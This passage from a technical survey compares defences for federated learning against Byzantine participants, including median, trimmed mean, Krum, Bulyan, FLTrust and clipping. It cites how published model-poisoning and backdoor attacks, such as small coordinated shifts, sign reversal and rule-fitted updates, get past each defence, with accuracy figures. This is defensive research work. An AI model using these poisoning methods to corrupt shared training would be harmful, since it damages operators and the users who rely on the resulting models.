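In a similar test without any attack, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 84.2% for the same rule. In the mixed case, the attacker used images from its one genuine participant to generate artificial images for all the invented participants, which made their false updates more effective. This mixed attack is nearly as damaging as the one that costs eighty times as much. With 25 participants per round, the attacker would hardly ever have held a majority, so f was almost always below n/2 when the losses occurred.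 Staying below that limit makes a defence possible but doesn't ensure that any particular defence is good.

Counting participants is useful only if each one is hard to create. El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that honest machines can verify the source of every message. This is possible in a company's own data centre, but on the open internet verification shows only which account sent a message, and one person can own a thousand accounts. A mail filter that learns from incoming messages has no accounts to check. In both cases the operator can still limit how much any one source contributes. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping the size of each participant's dataset was a very effective defence against data poisoning, though this also depends on telling the sources apart.

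A Byzantine server doesn't need to get past any aggregation rule, since it can change the model directly. El Mhamdi and colleagues handle this by running several copies of the server. Their method needs at least 2f + 1 participants if f of them are Byzantine, and at least 3f + 1 servers if f of the servers are. Each participant fetches the model from one server and checks it against its own estimate of the next model. If the model has moved too far, or its gradients have changed too abruptly, the participant switches to another server. The servers periodically compare their models and bring them closer together. A majority of honest servers would be enough if each participant fetched the model from every server in every round, but that takes far more communication. The method with less communication still lost about 5% accuracy and took around 24% longer to train than ordinary software. Most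 operators assume that their own server is honest, which is reasonable if they state the assumption.

### How strong real attackers are

Researchers disagree sharply about whether Byzantine participants matter in practice. Much attack research assumes that 20% or more of participants are Byzantine. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, pointed out that controlling 25% of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would take 250 million phones. At their price of $25 for a cheap phone, that comes to more than $6 billion, before the cost of breaking into the phones and avoiding detection. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make more money by stealing passwords than by attacking the model.

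They simulated populations of 1,000 to 34,000 participants, with 25 to 50 drawn per round, and ran both existing attacks and stronger ones of their own that aimed to lower accuracy in general. Even with the plain average, the losses at what they considered realistic shares were modest in most cases:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
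| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They attribute this to sampling. If 0.01% of a large population is Byzantine and the server draws 50 participants per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. They also tried norm bounding, which shrinks any update above a set size and takes no more computation than averaging. At realistic shares of Byzantine participants, it kept every loss to 1 percentage point or less, as did the more elaborate rules.

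These results are good evidence for using simple defences but weaker evidence for using none. A nine-point fall on Purchase is not small. The paper also gives conflicting figures for FEMNIST, putting the loss from model poisoning at about 2 points in its results section but 10 elsewhere. The experimenters scored each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so an attack that ruined the model late in training might barely affect the score. An operator could use the model from that best round only if they had saved earlier versions and had trusted data to choose between them.

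The study also assumes that the operator has already kept out fake participants, and it doesn't test backdoors or attacks that target particular cases. Mozaffari and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the study, accept that Gboard is well protected against fake participants but argue that applications built on third-party software may not be.

Other replies dispute the claim that strong attacks need unrealistic knowledge. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) presents an attack that needs no information about the honest participants, and it defeated eight leading defences on five datasets. Its false updates push in a consistent direction from round to round, whereas those of earlier attacks partly cancelled out. *XFED* (2026) also removes the need for collusion, because each compromised device computes its false update alone.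 The paper argues that malware which spreads quietly could give an attacker a significant share of participants. That is possible, but the malware would still have to find the training app on each infected phone and take control of what the app sends. Both papers show that attackers need to know less than sceptics supposed, but neither settles how many participants an attacker could control.

The most recent evidence for the sceptics comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*. They calculate that if a server draws 10 of 100 participants at random, an attacker who wants a 99% chance of having at least four in a round must control 71 of the 100. That is a fair objection to experiments that place a fixed number of attackers in every round, but an operator could still face four attackers in some rounds. With only 10 of the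 100 compromised, the top of the range these researchers call practical, four or more appear in about 0.8% of rounds.

They also reran six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions, with random selection, 1% to 10% of participants compromised, unequal data and unreliable connections. Several attacks that had seemed almost unbeatable became weak or erratic. On a set of hospital records, one attack stayed effective while three others mostly failed. On images and text, several still succeeded, and the researchers conclude that backdoors remain a real threat. They left out their results on general attacks because the results were incomplete, so the newest study does not test the central claim of Shejwalkar and colleagues.

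Both sides would probably agree with the finding by Chen, Zhao and colleagues that 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed listed no defence against poisoning. The tests that support relaxed assumptions show small losses when the server at least limits the size of updates, which many operators may not be doing.

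## Choosing a rule for combining updates

An operator who has settled on values for n and f still has to choose an aggregation rule. The alternatives to the plain average all limit the effect of one huge number, but they differ in how many Byzantine participants they tolerate, how long they take to compute and which attacks still work against them.

The table shows where the mail filter's threshold settles under each rule in two tests. Nine honest participants favour thresholds from 4.6 to 5.4, and training on their data alone settles at 5.0. In the first test, a tenth participant is Byzantine and sends updates that favour 9. In the second, four Byzantine participants send updates that favour 100. The operator sets f correctly in both tests.

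| Rule | One of ten favours 9 | Four of thirteen favour 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.4 | 34.2 |
| Average with updates capped at 0.5 | 5.06 | 5.24 |
| Median | 5.05 | 5.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 5.05 | 5.2 |
| Geometric median | 5.05 | 5.2 |
| Krum | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| MultiKrum | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Bulyan | 4.95 or 5.05, depending on ties | needs 19 participants |

If the attackers favoured a million instead of 100, the second column would change only for the plain average. But a test with one parameter and crude attackers hides weaknesses in all of these rules that show up in harder cases.

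### Rules that treat each parameter separately

The coordinate-wise median works on one parameter at a time. The server sorts the n values it received for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. As long as fewer than half of the values are Byzantine, the result stays within the range of the honest values, however extreme the attackers' numbers are. According to *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), this takes on the order of n × d operations for a model with d parameters, the same order as averaging.

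The median discards whatever only a minority of participants have learned. Suppose only one of ten participants gets mail containing the word "escrow". Its update changes the weight of that word, and the other nine send zero. The median is zero in every round, so the filter never learns the word, even though nobody is attacking.

The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest, which gives a similar guarantee. A false value can survive the trimming only if at least f other values lie above it and f below. At most f − 1 of the other values are Byzantine, so a surviving false value lies between two honest ones. Sorting makes the trimmed mean slightly slower than the median, at about d × n log n operations. The trimmed mean discards less honest information when f is small, but it depends on a good estimate of f.

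Both rules work better when each participant has more data. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analysed them for honest participants whose examples all come from the same source. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) restates the result: the attackers' contribution to the error is proportional to the Byzantine share divided by the square root of the number of examples each participant holds. Giving every participant a hundred times more examples therefore cuts the attackers' effect by a factor of ten, because honest updates agree more closely and a false update must be closer to them to go unnoticed. The attackers' effect is relatively large when the participants are phones with a few dozen examples each.

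### Rules that compare whole updates

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all n updates. The average minimises the total squared distance, so an update pulls on it harder the further away it is. With plain distances, every update pulls equally hard, and an attacker gains nothing by moving from 9 to 100. No formula gives the point, so the server approximates it in repeated steps, which takes little computation. As with the median, the server doesn't need to know f. But Byzantine participants who all pull the same way can still shift the result, by an amount that depends on how widely the honest updates are spread.

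Blanchard and colleagues instead picked one of the updates the server had received. They first considered the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. This rule withstands one Byzantine participant but not two. Suppose two attackers join the nine honest participants and favour 105 and 15. The first attacker's 105 moves the average of all eleven values to exactly 15, which is the second attacker's value. A value equal to the average always has the smallest total squared distance to the others, so the rule picks 15.

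With Krum, the server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, ignoring more distant updates, and uses the update with the lowest score. A false update can be chosen only if it is close to many others. If at most f participants are Byzantine, any neighbours beyond that number must come from honest participants.

The original version counts the n − f − 2 nearest other updates. The results in the table use the definition of Bareilles and colleagues, which counts the n − f nearest updates, including the update itself. The choice matters slightly in the first test, where the original version produces a three-way tie between 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1.

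Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates. With 100 participants, that means 4,950 distances, or about 50 times the work of averaging. It also uses only one participant's update, which makes learning slower and noisier. If that participant is Byzantine, its entire update goes into the model.

MultiKrum uses the same scores but averages the m lowest-scoring updates. Krum is the case m = 1, and the largest usual choice is m = n − f. In both tests, that largest choice averages exactly the nine honest updates. In *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) measured a 19% overhead for MultiKrum compared with ordinary TensorFlow, in a real training system with no attack under way.

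### Capping the size of updates

Clipping, or norm bounding, shrinks any update longer than a cap C to length C, without changing its direction, before the server averages the updates. If f of the n participants are Byzantine, together they can then add at most fC/n to the average. The method doesn't require an estimate of f.

The cap C is hard to choose. With a cap of 0.5, the filter settles at 5.06 in the first test and 5.24 in the second. A cap of 5 has no effect in the first test, where the filter still ends at 5.4, and in the second test the filter ends at 7.2. But a tight cap slows training. If the threshold starts at 8.0, honest gradients average 3, and a cap of 0.5 cuts the first step from 1.5 to 0.25.

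Clipping also never removes an attacker, so a small malicious change repeated in every round gets through in full. Clipping was still enough protection in simulations by Shejwalkar and colleagues, where Byzantine participants were very rare.

### What the robustness coefficient guarantees

Researchers compare these rules with a single number, the robustness coefficient κ. Take any n updates and any group S of n − f participants, and write V̄ for the average of that group's updates. The coefficient is the largest possible value of

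‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄‖² ÷ (average over i in S of ‖Vᵢ − V̄‖²).

The numerator is the rule's squared error if S is the honest group, and the denominator is the variance of that group's updates. The definition covers every group S because the server doesn't know which one is honest.

In the first threshold test, the honest updates have a variance of 0.067. The average is off by 0.4, so the ratio of its squared error to that variance is 2.4. The median is off by 0.05, which gives a ratio of 0.04. In the second test, the average's ratio is about 12,800. This ratio grows without limit as the attackers' updates move farther from the honest ones, so the average has no finite coefficient. Clipping with a fixed cap has none either, because a capped attacker still moves the result a little when the honest updates are identical and their variance is zero.

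A finite coefficient guarantees something about the whole training run. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues assume that every honest participant computes its gradient on all its data, and that the server keeps the model from the round with the smallest combined update. After T rounds with a suitable learning rate, that model satisfies

(size of the honest gradient)² ≤ 4κG² + 4sΔ/T.

Here G² is the largest variance between honest participants' gradients, s is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and Δ is the starting error minus the lowest possible error. The last term disappears as training continues, but the first does not.

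For the threshold, the honest gradient is w − 5.0 and G² is 0.067. With ten participants and f = 1, the trimmed mean's coefficient is at most 0.84, so the threshold ends up within 0.47 of 5.0 whatever the tenth participant sends. Krum's coefficient is at most 6.56, so the same formula puts the threshold within 1.32 of 5.0. Both rules did much better than these bounds against an attacker who favoured 9, which is normal for a worst-case guarantee.

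The guarantee covers only the gradient, and a neural network can have a tiny gradient at a point where it still makes many mistakes. When participants use random batches of data, as they usually do, a similar result holds on average but not for every run.

### The 2026 bounds for MultiKrum

MultiKrum was popular for years before Bareilles and colleagues gave the first bounds on its robustness coefficient and tightened the bounds for Krum. Damaskinos and colleagues had proved in 2019 that training with MultiKrum still converges, but had not bounded how far attackers could push each step.

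They argue that an update with a low score can't lie far from the honest average, because at least n − 2f of its n − f close neighbours are honest. They also argue that the other chosen updates dilute the Byzantine ones, since at most f of the m chosen are Byzantine. This dilution improves the bound only when m is large enough, above about 17% of n when f is small.

The table gives the known bounds for 20 participants with f = 4. The bounds for the median, the geometric median and the trimmed mean follow from the formulas of Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, who also proved the lower bound that applies to every rule.

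| Rule | Coefficient is at least | Coefficient is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | no general limit |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| MultiKrum (m = 16) | 1.33 | 4.43 |
| Median, geometric median | 1.00 | 7.11 |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.77 (8 before 2026) |

These figures show that MultiKrum's worst case is at least four times the floor, but they don't prove that it beats Krum, because the two ranges overlap. As an example of a bad case, suppose twelve honest participants favour 5.0, four honest ones favour 4.0 and four attackers favour 5.99. The attackers are slightly closer to the main group than the honest minority is, so MultiKrum keeps them and drops the minority. It returns 5.25, while the honest average is 4.75 and the plain average of all twenty values is 5.0.

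The trimmed mean has the best proven bound, but an operator shouldn't read the table as a ranking. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with 17 participants, four of them Byzantine, and very unequal data. They reported each rule's accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Without an attack, the model reached 98.0% accuracy.

| Rule | Upper bound on coefficient | Accuracy under worst attack |
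|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 8.35 | 57.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.85 | 27.5% |
| Median | 8.35 | 19.5% |
| Krum | 8.42 | 10.2% |

The median and the geometric median have the same bound but very different results, perhaps partly because the bounds are loose. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and both medians as an open problem. None of the four results is acceptable for a deployed model. Unequal data cause much of the damage, and there are fixes for that.

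### Why large models are harder to protect

A rule that measures distances can miss a large change to a single parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each. Two honest updates then lie about 0.01 × √2,000,000 = 14.1 apart. A Byzantine participant sends the honest average in every parameter except one, to which it adds 9. Its distance from an honest update is about

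√(1,000,000 × 0.01² + 9²) = √181 = 13.5.

The false update is closer to an honest update than two honest updates are to each other, so Krum selects the false one. The attacker has moved one parameter by 900 standard deviations. If that parameter is the filter's threshold and the learning rate is 0.5, the threshold moves by 4.5 in one round.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) pointed out that an attacker's leeway on one parameter grows like √d, where d is the number of parameters. Honest updates differ slightly from each other on every parameter, and the attacker can concentrate a deviation of the same total size in just one. Krum's convergence proof still holds, but it doesn't rule out convergence to a bad model.

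The same paper introduced Bulyan as a remedy. The server runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly, each time moving the selected update to a shortlist, until the shortlist has n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the n − 4f shortlisted values closest to their median, which excludes the lone extreme value. Bulyan requires a stricter condition, n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of participants may be Byzantine. Damaskinos and colleagues measured an overhead of 43%, more than twice that of MultiKrum. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) points out that false values hidden within the honest range can still pass both of Bulyan's steps.

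Rules that treat each parameter separately block a single large change but are vulnerable to many small ones. If attackers can shift each of a million parameters by 0.002, the combined update moves by 0.002 × √1,000,000 = 2, which may be more than the length of the true gradient. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) lists worst-case errors that grow like √(εd) for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, where ε is the Byzantine share and d is the number of parameters. The best possible error grows like √ε, regardless of model size. Filtering methods from robust statistics achieve this, but their running time grows like d³. For a million parameters, that is on the order of 10¹⁸ operations per round for each Byzantine participant assumed.

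The robustness coefficient hides this problem because it compares the error with the honest variance summed over all parameters, and that sum also grows with the model. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) instead compares the error with the variance in the most variable direction. A rule that meets this stricter standard can improve the guarantee by up to a factor of √d when honest updates vary about equally in all directions.

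Distances between updates also become less informative as models grow. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, measured the gap between the largest and smallest distances among vectors, divided by the smallest, and found that it shrinks as the number of dimensions rises. Their method therefore compares only the parameters it rates as most important.

### Rules that use trusted data

Every rule so far needs an honest majority. A server with trusted data, meaning examples that no participant can influence, can do without one.

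*FLTrust* (2020) is the best-known method of this kind. The server collects a small clean dataset and, in each round, trains on it to produce its own update V₀. It then gives participant i the trust score

tᵢ = max(0, cos(Vᵢ, V₀)).

The cosine is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. The server rescales every update to the length of V₀ and averages them, weighted by trust score. An update that opposes the server's therefore gets no weight, and an update's size does not affect its influence. On six datasets, models trained this way were as good as models trained by plain averaging with no attack, even when a large share of participants were malicious and used attacks designed to defeat FLTrust.

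In the threshold example, suppose 5.1 fits the server's trusted data best. An update to one parameter can only go up or down, so every update that survives becomes an exact copy of the server's, and training settles at 5.1 even if another threshold fits the participants' data better. With many parameters, the participants have much more influence, but the server still uses its trusted data to determine which directions count.

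Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, score each participant's model by its error instead of scoring the direction of its update. Each participant sends a whole updated model, and the server measures its error on the trusted data. A clustering step splits the models into a low-error group and a high-error group, and the server averages the low-error group. Suppose eleven attackers who favour 100 join the nine honest participants. The median is then 100, while the clustering rule returns 5.0 if the trusted data favour 5.1.

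This method works without a value for f and needs only one honest participant, but everyone must take part in every round and honest participants must have similar data. It also always makes two groups, even when there is nobody to exclude. With the nine honest participants alone, it would drop those who favour 4.6 and 4.7 and return 5.1. The experiments used ten participants and did not test coordinated attacks.

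*Bant* (2025) also uses each participant's record from earlier rounds. According to MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026), the server checks whether each update reduces the error on its trusted data and combines the result with that record. A single unlucky update therefore does little harm to an honest participant. A variant, SimBant, compares each participant's predictions on the trusted data with the server's own.

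The researchers tested Bant and SimBant on heart recordings and scored models by the G-mean, which is high only if a model does well on every class. When 60% of participants trained on flipped labels, Bant scored 0.956 and Zeno, an older method that also uses trusted data, scored 0.014. When 80% of participants sent the average of the honest updates with its sign reversed, SimBant scored 0.955 and most competitors scored below 0.20.

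Good trusted data are hard to get in the cases where federated learning is attractive. A company that trains a keyboard on private messages uses federated learning because it can't collect those messages itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues have an outside organisation hold the trusted data and audit the updates, but then the operator has to trust the auditor, and the auditor sees every participant's update. They also warn that if the trusted data differ from the participants' data, the reference update moves further from the honest ones and false updates become harder to spot.

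Choosing representative examples matters as much as keeping them clean. If fifty trusted messages include no invoices, an update that makes the filter block every invoice will look harmless.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

Almost all of these rules assume the server can read each participant's update. Many operators would prefer to hide individual updates from the server, since an update can reveal a good deal about the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the updates.

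Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A, B and C have updates of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. A and B share 57, A and C share −12, and B and C share 30. A sends 0.2 + 57 − 12 = 45.2, B sends −0.1 − 57 + 30 = −27.1 and C sends 0.3 + 12 − 30 = −17.7. Each number is meaningless on its own, but the three add up to 0.4, the true total. Real systems do this for every parameter and also handle participants who drop out halfway.

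A server that knows only the sum of the updates can combine them only by plain averaging, because it can't sort the individual values, measure distances between them or score them against trusted data. Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing*, note that designers usually develop robust rules without regard to privacy. Such a rule can in principle run on encrypted updates, but they say this often takes a prohibitive amount of computation and communication.

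A less demanding workaround is for each participant to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the hidden update's length is at most the cap C and reveals nothing else. The server leaves out any update without a valid proof and adds up the rest. This gives the capped average, which performs as it did in the threshold tests. The proof has to cover every parameter, so it takes longer to produce for larger models. The proof also doesn't show whether the update came from real data, so an attacker who stays under the cap passes.

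Trusted hardware also allows the other rules. Some processors, such as Intel's with SGX, have a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. Participants verify which program is running there and send it their encrypted updates. The program can then compute a median or run MultiKrum and release only the result. But the operator and the participants have to trust the chip maker, and researchers have extracted secrets from SGX several times.

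A server can also hide individual updates by summing them in small groups. It might divide 100 participants into ten groups of ten, learn only each group's sum, and take the median of the ten group averages. This median tolerates four Byzantine participants, who can spoil at most four groups, but not five, who can spoil half of them. The median of 100 visible updates would tolerate up to 49, so hiding the updates greatly reduces robustness.

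### Matching the rule to the conditions

Capping takes so little compute that it can be combined with any of the other rules, and there is little reason to train without it. Which other rules to add depends mostly on how many participants may be Byzantine and what information the server can access.

| Conditions | Suitable rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Very large population, Byzantine participants rare | Capped average | Small, steady pushes get through |
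| Good estimate of f, similar honest data | Trimmed mean | Fails if f is set too low |
| Byzantine minority of unknown size, similar honest data | Median or geometric median | Small errors add up in large models, and the median ignores rare knowledge |
| Fewer than half Byzantine, mainly faults or crude attacks, few enough participants to compare in pairs | MultiKrum | Can miss a large change to one parameter |
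| Fewer than a quarter Byzantine, attacks on single parameters likely | Bulyan | Slower, and needs n ≥ 4f + 3 |
| Byzantine majority possible, representative trusted data available | FLTrust, loss-based clustering or Bant | Blind to whatever the trusted data leave out |
| Secure aggregation, no trusted hardware | Capped average with proofs of size | No check that updates come from real data |
| Secure aggregation, trusted hardware available | Whichever rule above fits, run inside the hardware | Depends on the chip's security |

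## Bad updates that look normal

A robust aggregation rule limits how far Byzantine participants can push the combined update in one round, but the limit is never zero. Honest updates differ from each other because participants hold different data and train on random batches. A false update that lies among the honest ones passes every test for outliers, so the rule has to let it affect the combined update.

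In a variant of the earlier test with thirteen participants, the four Byzantine participants favour a threshold of 5.4 instead of 100. One honest participant also favours 5.4, so the server receives five identical updates and has no grounds for distrusting the four Byzantine ones.

| Rule | Four favour 100 | Four favour 5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 34.2 | 5.12 |
| Median | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Trimmed mean (f = 4) | 5.2 | 5.2 |
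| MultiKrum (m = 9) | 5.0 | 5.29 |
| Krum | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The correct answer is 5.0, and every robust rule now does worse than the plain average. The trimmed mean drops the four highest values, which are all 5.4, and the four lowest, which are honest values from 4.6 to 4.9. The remaining values average 5.2. The plain average stays closer to 5.0 because it keeps the four low values. Krum and MultiKrum ignored the attackers who favoured 100, but they do worst here because they select updates with close neighbours, and five of the updates are identical.

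If each 0.1-wide band of scores contains 2% of messages, the plain average gets about 2.5% of decisions wrong, the median 4% and Krum 6%. These errors don't violate any guarantee. The median's squared error is 0.04, or 0.6 times the variance of the honest updates, which is well within its bound. The plain average is still a bad choice because an operator can't choose the attack.

### Small shifts in every parameter

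*A Little Is Enough* applied this idea to whole neural networks in 2019. The attackers compute honest updates on the devices they control and use them to estimate each parameter's mean and standard deviation across all updates. They all send the same false update, which differs modestly from the estimated mean in every parameter. For each parameter, a few honest values are further from the mean than the false one, so a rule that trims extremes removes honest values first. Krum is also vulnerable, because with a million parameters every honest update is far from the mean on some of them, unlike the false update.

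The experimenters first tested such small shifts with no defence in place. Moving every participant's parameters by one standard deviation cut accuracy from 59.6% to 20.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.1% to 82.4% on MNIST.

They then had 20% of participants send the shifted update on CIFAR-10. Relative to the original 59.6%, accuracy fell by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under the plain average. Krum's model was then right about one time in five. Even with only 5% of participants Byzantine, Krum lost a third of its accuracy. As in the threshold example, the plain average did best because it dilutes the false shift with all the honest updates.

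### Pushing training backwards

Robust rules guarantee that the combined update stays within some distance of the honest average. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) pointed out in *Fall of Empires* that direction also matters, because a gradient descent step reduces the loss only if the combined update points broadly the same way as the true gradient. Late in training the true gradient is short, so a deviation well within the permitted distance can reverse the update's direction.

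This happens in the threshold example when the threshold is 5.1. The honest gradients average 0.1, which should lower the threshold. With four attackers who favour 5.4, the median gradient is −0.1, so the threshold rises.

When the median is used to combine updates from 25 participants, 12 of them Byzantine, their theorem implies that attackers can reverse the update once the true gradient is below about 0.29 standard deviations of the honest participants' gradients in every parameter. This becomes easier as training nears its end.

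They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 25 participants, of whom 12 were Byzantine when the server used the median and 11 when it used Krum. The attackers sent the honest average with its sign reversed, scaled to various sizes. The median failed against large reversed updates. Krum withstood the largest but failed against those no larger than the honest average. When the attackers sent only zeros, training under the median stalled.

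These tests made nearly half the participants Byzantine, an extreme share, but they also help explain why earlier tests missed the problem. Krum's designers had tested it only against large reversed updates, which it can handle. Earlier tests of the median had used flipped labels, which probably put false values on both sides of the honest ones, where they partly cancel. An operator who tests a defence only against such crude attacks will learn little about it.

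### Attacks fitted to a known rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can test false updates on it before sending them. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) framed this as an optimisation problem in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. In each round, the attackers look for the false updates that push the shared model furthest in the opposite direction to the one it would have taken without the attack.

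They used 100 participants, 20 of them Byzantine, and gave the server the correct value of f. The table shows the error rates of a neural network trained on MNIST.

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Fitted attack, own devices' data only | Fitted attack, all honest updates known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% | 23% |
| Median | 6% | 16% | 28% | 32% |

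Against Krum and the median, attackers who knew only the data on their own devices did nearly as much damage as attackers who knew everything. The damage was greater on harder tasks. On microscope images of tissue from bowel cancer patients, the error under the trimmed mean rose from 17% to 69% for both kinds of attacker. Proofs show that the error of the trimmed mean and the median shrinks at the best possible rate. The attack doesn't contradict these proofs because, as Fang and colleagues point out, they leave out constant factors, which can determine whether a model is usable.

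*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) made these attacks stronger by searching more carefully for the largest push that the rule still accepts. It also introduced attacks for when the rule is unknown, which keep the false update about as close to the honest updates as those are to each other. Any robust rule has to allow roughly that much distance. The table gives the paper's results on CIFAR-10 with 20% of participants Byzantine. Losses are in percentage points, and the last column shows the better of two attacks.

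| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss when attackers know the rule and all updates | Loss when they know neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 43.6 | 30.2 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6% | 36.8 | 31.7 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 45.6 | 41.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 45.8 | 38.7 |
| Median | 65.5% | 40.9 | 39.5 |

Keeping the rule secret therefore protects a model only a little. The dataset matters more. On MNIST, the same fitted attack on the median lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points.

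The new attacks also defeated a defence that Fang and colleagues had proposed, in which the server measures how much each update harms the model on validation data and discards the most harmful. Fang and colleagues had already found that this worked only in some cases. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attacked a version built on the trimmed mean and brought the model close to random guessing on every dataset. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.1% to about 12%.

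Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence called divide-and-conquer. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates furthest along it, since a false update has to deviate in some direction to do harm. In the same CIFAR-10 setting, the worst loss was 6.1 points, even though the attacks included one they designed specifically against this defence. Their proof for the defence assumes that all honest participants draw their data from the same source.

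### Attackers who work alone

All the attacks so far assume that Byzantine participants coordinate. In *XFED*, the attackers work alone. Each compromised device computes its honest update and then shifts it in the opposite direction. It uses how much the shared model has been changing between rounds, which every participant can observe, to judge how large a shift will pass as normal.

The table shows how many points the attack lowered accuracy by when 20% of participants were Byzantine. On MNIST, all 100 participants took part in every round. On Purchase, the server drew 100 of 10,000 participants each round. Accuracy without an attack was 93% to 95% on MNIST and 72% to 75% on Purchase.

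| Method | Loss on MNIST | Loss on Purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 81.4 | 70.7 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 72.8 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 | 71.2 |
| Clipped clustering | 80.1 | 70.8 |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 71.0 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 | 10.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 61.0 |
| MultiKrum | 12.5 | 40.2 |
| Median | 12.2 | 44.7 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 2.9 |

SignGuard, FreqFed, clipped clustering and FLAME are newer defences that try to filter out suspicious updates before averaging the rest. Against this attack, they did about as well as no defence. The researchers think this is because the defences average in a false update unchanged if it doesn't look like an outlier, whereas the median and the trimmed mean still limit its effect on each parameter. The same four defences had looked strong against *PoisonedFL* (2024), an attack by Xie, Fang and Gong that pushes the model in one direction over many rounds.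 It lowered their accuracy on MNIST by no more than 7 points.

The Purchase results are a reason not to rely on the older rules instead. Part of the loss comes from the data, since the median lost 36 points and the trimmed mean 43 on Purchase even when the same 100 participants took part in every round. Drawing a new sample each round increased the losses. If 20% of a large population is Byzantine, a random sample of 100 contains more than 20 attackers in about 44% of rounds, and a rule configured for f = 20 has no guarantee in those rounds.

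FLTrust held up best, but only when its trusted data was representative. In another test on Purchase, one class made up 70% of the trusted data instead of 10%. Accuracy without any attack fell from 73.9% to 61.9%, and the accuracy lost to the attack rose from 8.8 to 14.8 points.

Shejwalkar and colleagues would regard 20% as far more than a real attacker could control in a large public system. On MNIST, the attack broke the four filtering defences and FoolsGold with 5% of participants, which is still a high share by their estimates.

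### Attackers who change their behaviour

A Byzantine participant can also send honest updates in some rounds, to build trust or to make the number of attackers hard to predict. A fixed f is then too high in some rounds and too low in others.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, designed a defence for this case. The server must know at least two participants that are certainly honest. In each round it does the following:

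1. It finds the two directions in which the updates vary most and compares the updates only along those.
2. It groups updates that lie close together, using the distance between two of the known honest participants to decide what counts as close, and looks for the group that matches them.
3. It adds artificial points around the edge of that group and repeats the grouping, so that honest updates lying slightly apart can join.
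4. It averages the original, full updates of the participants in the final group.

The new method was tested with 20 participants on CIFAR-10, where plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy without an attack. Byzantine participants switched between honest updates and the small coordinated shifts described in *A Little Is Enough*. With up to two attackers, the new method reached 81.0%, FLTrust 56.5% and the median 31.9%. With up to twelve, the new method reached 80.7%, FLTrust 20.2% and every other method less than 18%. FLTrust's earlier success against Byzantine majorities therefore didn't extend to this subtler attack.

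Because the method compares only two directions, attackers who know it can stay close to the known honest participants along those two and deviate in all the others. When the researchers tested this attack with 60% of participants Byzantine, their method still reached 94.7% accuracy, while the other methods reached between 70% and 76%. Those figures are too high for CIFAR-10 and probably come from MNIST, where false updates do less harm, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would do on harder tasks. The method also depends entirely on the known honest participants. A group of hospitals might be able to vouch for two of its members, but a company that trains on customers' phones would probably have to supply its own devices.

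### How small biases add up

Fang and colleagues expected small deviations to accumulate over many rounds. Suppose nine honest participants each send a gradient for one parameter. The true gradient is zero, and each participant's gradient has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.33. If attackers shift the combined update by 0.1 in the same direction every round, the shift accumulates, while the noise largely cancels because it takes either sign.

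| Rounds | Total shift | Typical total noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.5 |

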